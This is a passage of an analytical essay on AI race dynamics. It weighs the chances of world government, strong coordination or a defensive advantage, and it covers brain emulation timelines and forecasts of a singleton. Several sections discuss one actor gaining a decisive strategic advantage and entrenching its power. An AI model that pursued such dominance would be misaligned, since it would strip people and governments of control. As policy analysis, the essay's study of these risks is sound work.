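Countries might form such a government by consent. They already have similar rules on some matters, such as human cloning, but international bodies mostly can't make a state obey. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries get civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are trying to build nuclear weapons. A new ideology might achieve more. Someone in the year 600 who wondered which state would control the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

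Conquest is the other route, and uneven growth could make it possible. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about three quarters of world output, and reaching 95% would require about 108-fold growth. Even that would take less than seven months if the country's whole economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects of an emulation economy, and other countries grew at today's rate. But growth could also speed up in many countries at nearly the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

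Strong coordination has better precedents. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Everyone moved along one spot each day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Governments have also cooperated successfully to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A common pace would be harder to police, because teams can't see how fast their competitors are working as easily as a fisher can see another boat in his spot.

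Rivals also keep secrets that would help them reach a deal if shared. The United States can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without making them more vulnerable to one. Cryptography might eventually let a state prove such a fact without revealing anything else, and reliable lie detectors would let leaders show how determined they are. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by reading each other's code. Assadi is not convinced, because if those systems resemble today's, each other's code may be about as hard for them to understand as brains are for people. Better technology might also make deception more effective.

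Agreement would be easier if people came to want the same things. Many political disputes may be about facts, which research could settle, and moral views might converge with enough reflection. Nobody can predict when either would happen, so a team whose race lasts a year or two can expect little help from them.

On defence, Assadi is undecided. None of this evidence justifies a failure chance close to zero for any of the three conditions.

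### How the conditions affect each other

Multiplying the three chances as if they were independent would be a mistake, because the same events can change all of them. Fast growth makes a monopoly more likely, since it turns a short lead into a large advantage in size, and it leaves less time to negotiate a treaty. Slow growth has the opposite effects. Distrust works against all three conditions, because it makes states less willing to hand power to a common government, less able to agree, and perhaps more inclined to develop offensive weapons.

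The next table shows the difference this makes. In each pair, the two cases are equally likely, and the failure chances still average 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Case | No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | All three fail | Average of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 35% | 32% |
| Slow growth | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 29% | |
| Hostile world | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 60% | 38% |
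| Trusting world | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 16% | |

Uncertainty about growth hardly changes the total probability, because the effects on monopoly and on treaties nearly cancel. Uncertainty about trust raises the total from 34% to 38%, and the total differs by much more than that between a hostile world and a trusting one. This suggests that improving relations between rivals may do more for consultation than changing the rate of growth, although slower growth would also leave more time.

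Visible danger makes agreement easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down by choice once the danger is high enough. But the danger has to become visible early. If the first convincing accident happens when one developer is a few weeks from a decisive strategic advantage, that developer has less reason to accept a treaty and its rivals have less to offer it.

The chance of a monopoly also depends on whether technology favours defenders or attackers. Assadi notes that the more it favours defenders, the faster one country has to pull ahead to overwhelm the others. If it favours attackers, a monopoly could come early and be hard to reverse. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, an essay on how advanced AI might change the balance of power, argues that a decisive advantage is unlikely to pass through several groups without one of them using it to entrench itself.

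### Who the rivals of an emulated team would be

Shulman and Hanson mostly imagined emulation projects competing with each other. AI developers now seem much more likely rivals, because brain emulation is far behind AI.

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer model, and recording is the least advanced of the three. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* cover about half of its roughly 300 neurons, and only for a few minutes. Mapping has improved faster. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for small animals such as flies, but it would have to fall to one cent for a map of a human brain to cost $1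 billion.

The closest simulation of a human brain so far ran at Fudan University in 2024. It simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan.

The most advanced work on brain emulation is currently on fruit flies. In 2024 a model based on the full wiring diagram of a fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons, reproduced some of the brain activity involved in feeding and grooming. In September 2026 enthusiasts connected a newer map, of a male fly's central nervous system, to video games and a robot. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not cover the whole path from the senses to movement. The map records how many connections link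 two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each.

Companies are more optimistic. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems had connected a model of over 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years. Eon had published the brain model, which relies on the 2024 research, but had not published the new part, the connection to the body.

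Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion. His optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says a few decades, but it isn't independent evidence because it presents the same report, which one of the institute's scientists helped write.

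Schons also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any particular person. Shulman's schemes for picking trustworthy people and copying them would then require a further advance.

### If fast AI systems come first

Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research, the end of 2028, is about 20 years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Emulation would come first only if AI stalled for decades or brain emulation received far more money. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* comes to the same conclusion. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Anthropic's Claude helped write the paper and produced most of the appendices, so the detailed cost estimates deserve some caution.

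According to this essay, even AGI would need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to produce an emulation. Someone would still have to test the method on mice, then slice, stain and photograph a brain. Schons also doubts that AI can remove these delays, since chemistry and physics determine how long the steps take.

The essay estimates that the first emulations would run at only one to five times human speed, because a detailed simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and thousands of chips must all finish each step before the next begins. Each emulation would need about 20,000 advanced chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

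These figures assume detailed models of neurons and hardware similar to today's. The essay cites Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the brain's mental work might need about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed simulation does. If engineers could simplify emulations that far, or build specialized chips to run them, Hanson's speed-up of 1,000 might still be possible, but probably not at first.

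At a speed-up of five, a two-day poll would last ten subjective days, and a three-month assembly 15 months. The emulations could easily wait that long, but rival AI systems might think 100 times as fast as people and would already be ahead. An emulated team that starts behind an AI developer has a negative lead in the affordability condition, so it can't wait for even one poll unless a common rule also holds the AI developers back or they can't harm the team.

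The essay's rough guess is about a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree on a moratorium on AI. The moratorium would also have to last until the emulations existed. If it had a constant risk of collapse and lasted 12 months on average, it would survive a 12-month emulation project only 37% of the time.

The race argument then applies mainly to the other kind of accelerated team, people who work through fast AI systems. The developers and governments that control those systems would decide whether to consult. So far, no developer has a large measured lead, and no agreement sets the developers' pace.

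### Forecasts of one dominant actor or several

Few people have published a probability that one actor will end up in charge. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) combines forecasts from 54 users of a forecasting website and puts the chance at 50%, with a range of 17% to 74%. Metaculus' *will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) also combines forecasts from 54 users, and puts the chance that one company will dominate the economy five years after AGI at 7%, with a range of 2% to 16%.

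These answers are compatible, because a singleton need not be a company and could take decades to form. Together they suggest that a private developer is unlikely to rule the world, at least within five years. But the groups are small, and the first range is wide enough to include almost any opinion.

In the illustrative calculation, a 50% chance of a singleton would replace the 0.8 with 0.5 and lower the result from 34% to 21%. That is probably too low, because Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes stable alliances and self-enforcing moral codes, which Assadi might count as strong coordination. If the singleton estimate already includes those cases, the chance that the coordination condition fails should be higher. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 gives a result of 27%.

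A singleton also removes competition only for the team that forms it. If there were a 50% chance of a singleton, and ten teams were equally likely to be the one that formed it, each would have a 5% chance of doing so. If one did, the other nine could consult the public only with its permission. A common rule or a strong defensive advantage could protect all ten, so a team that doesn't expect to come first has more to gain from those.
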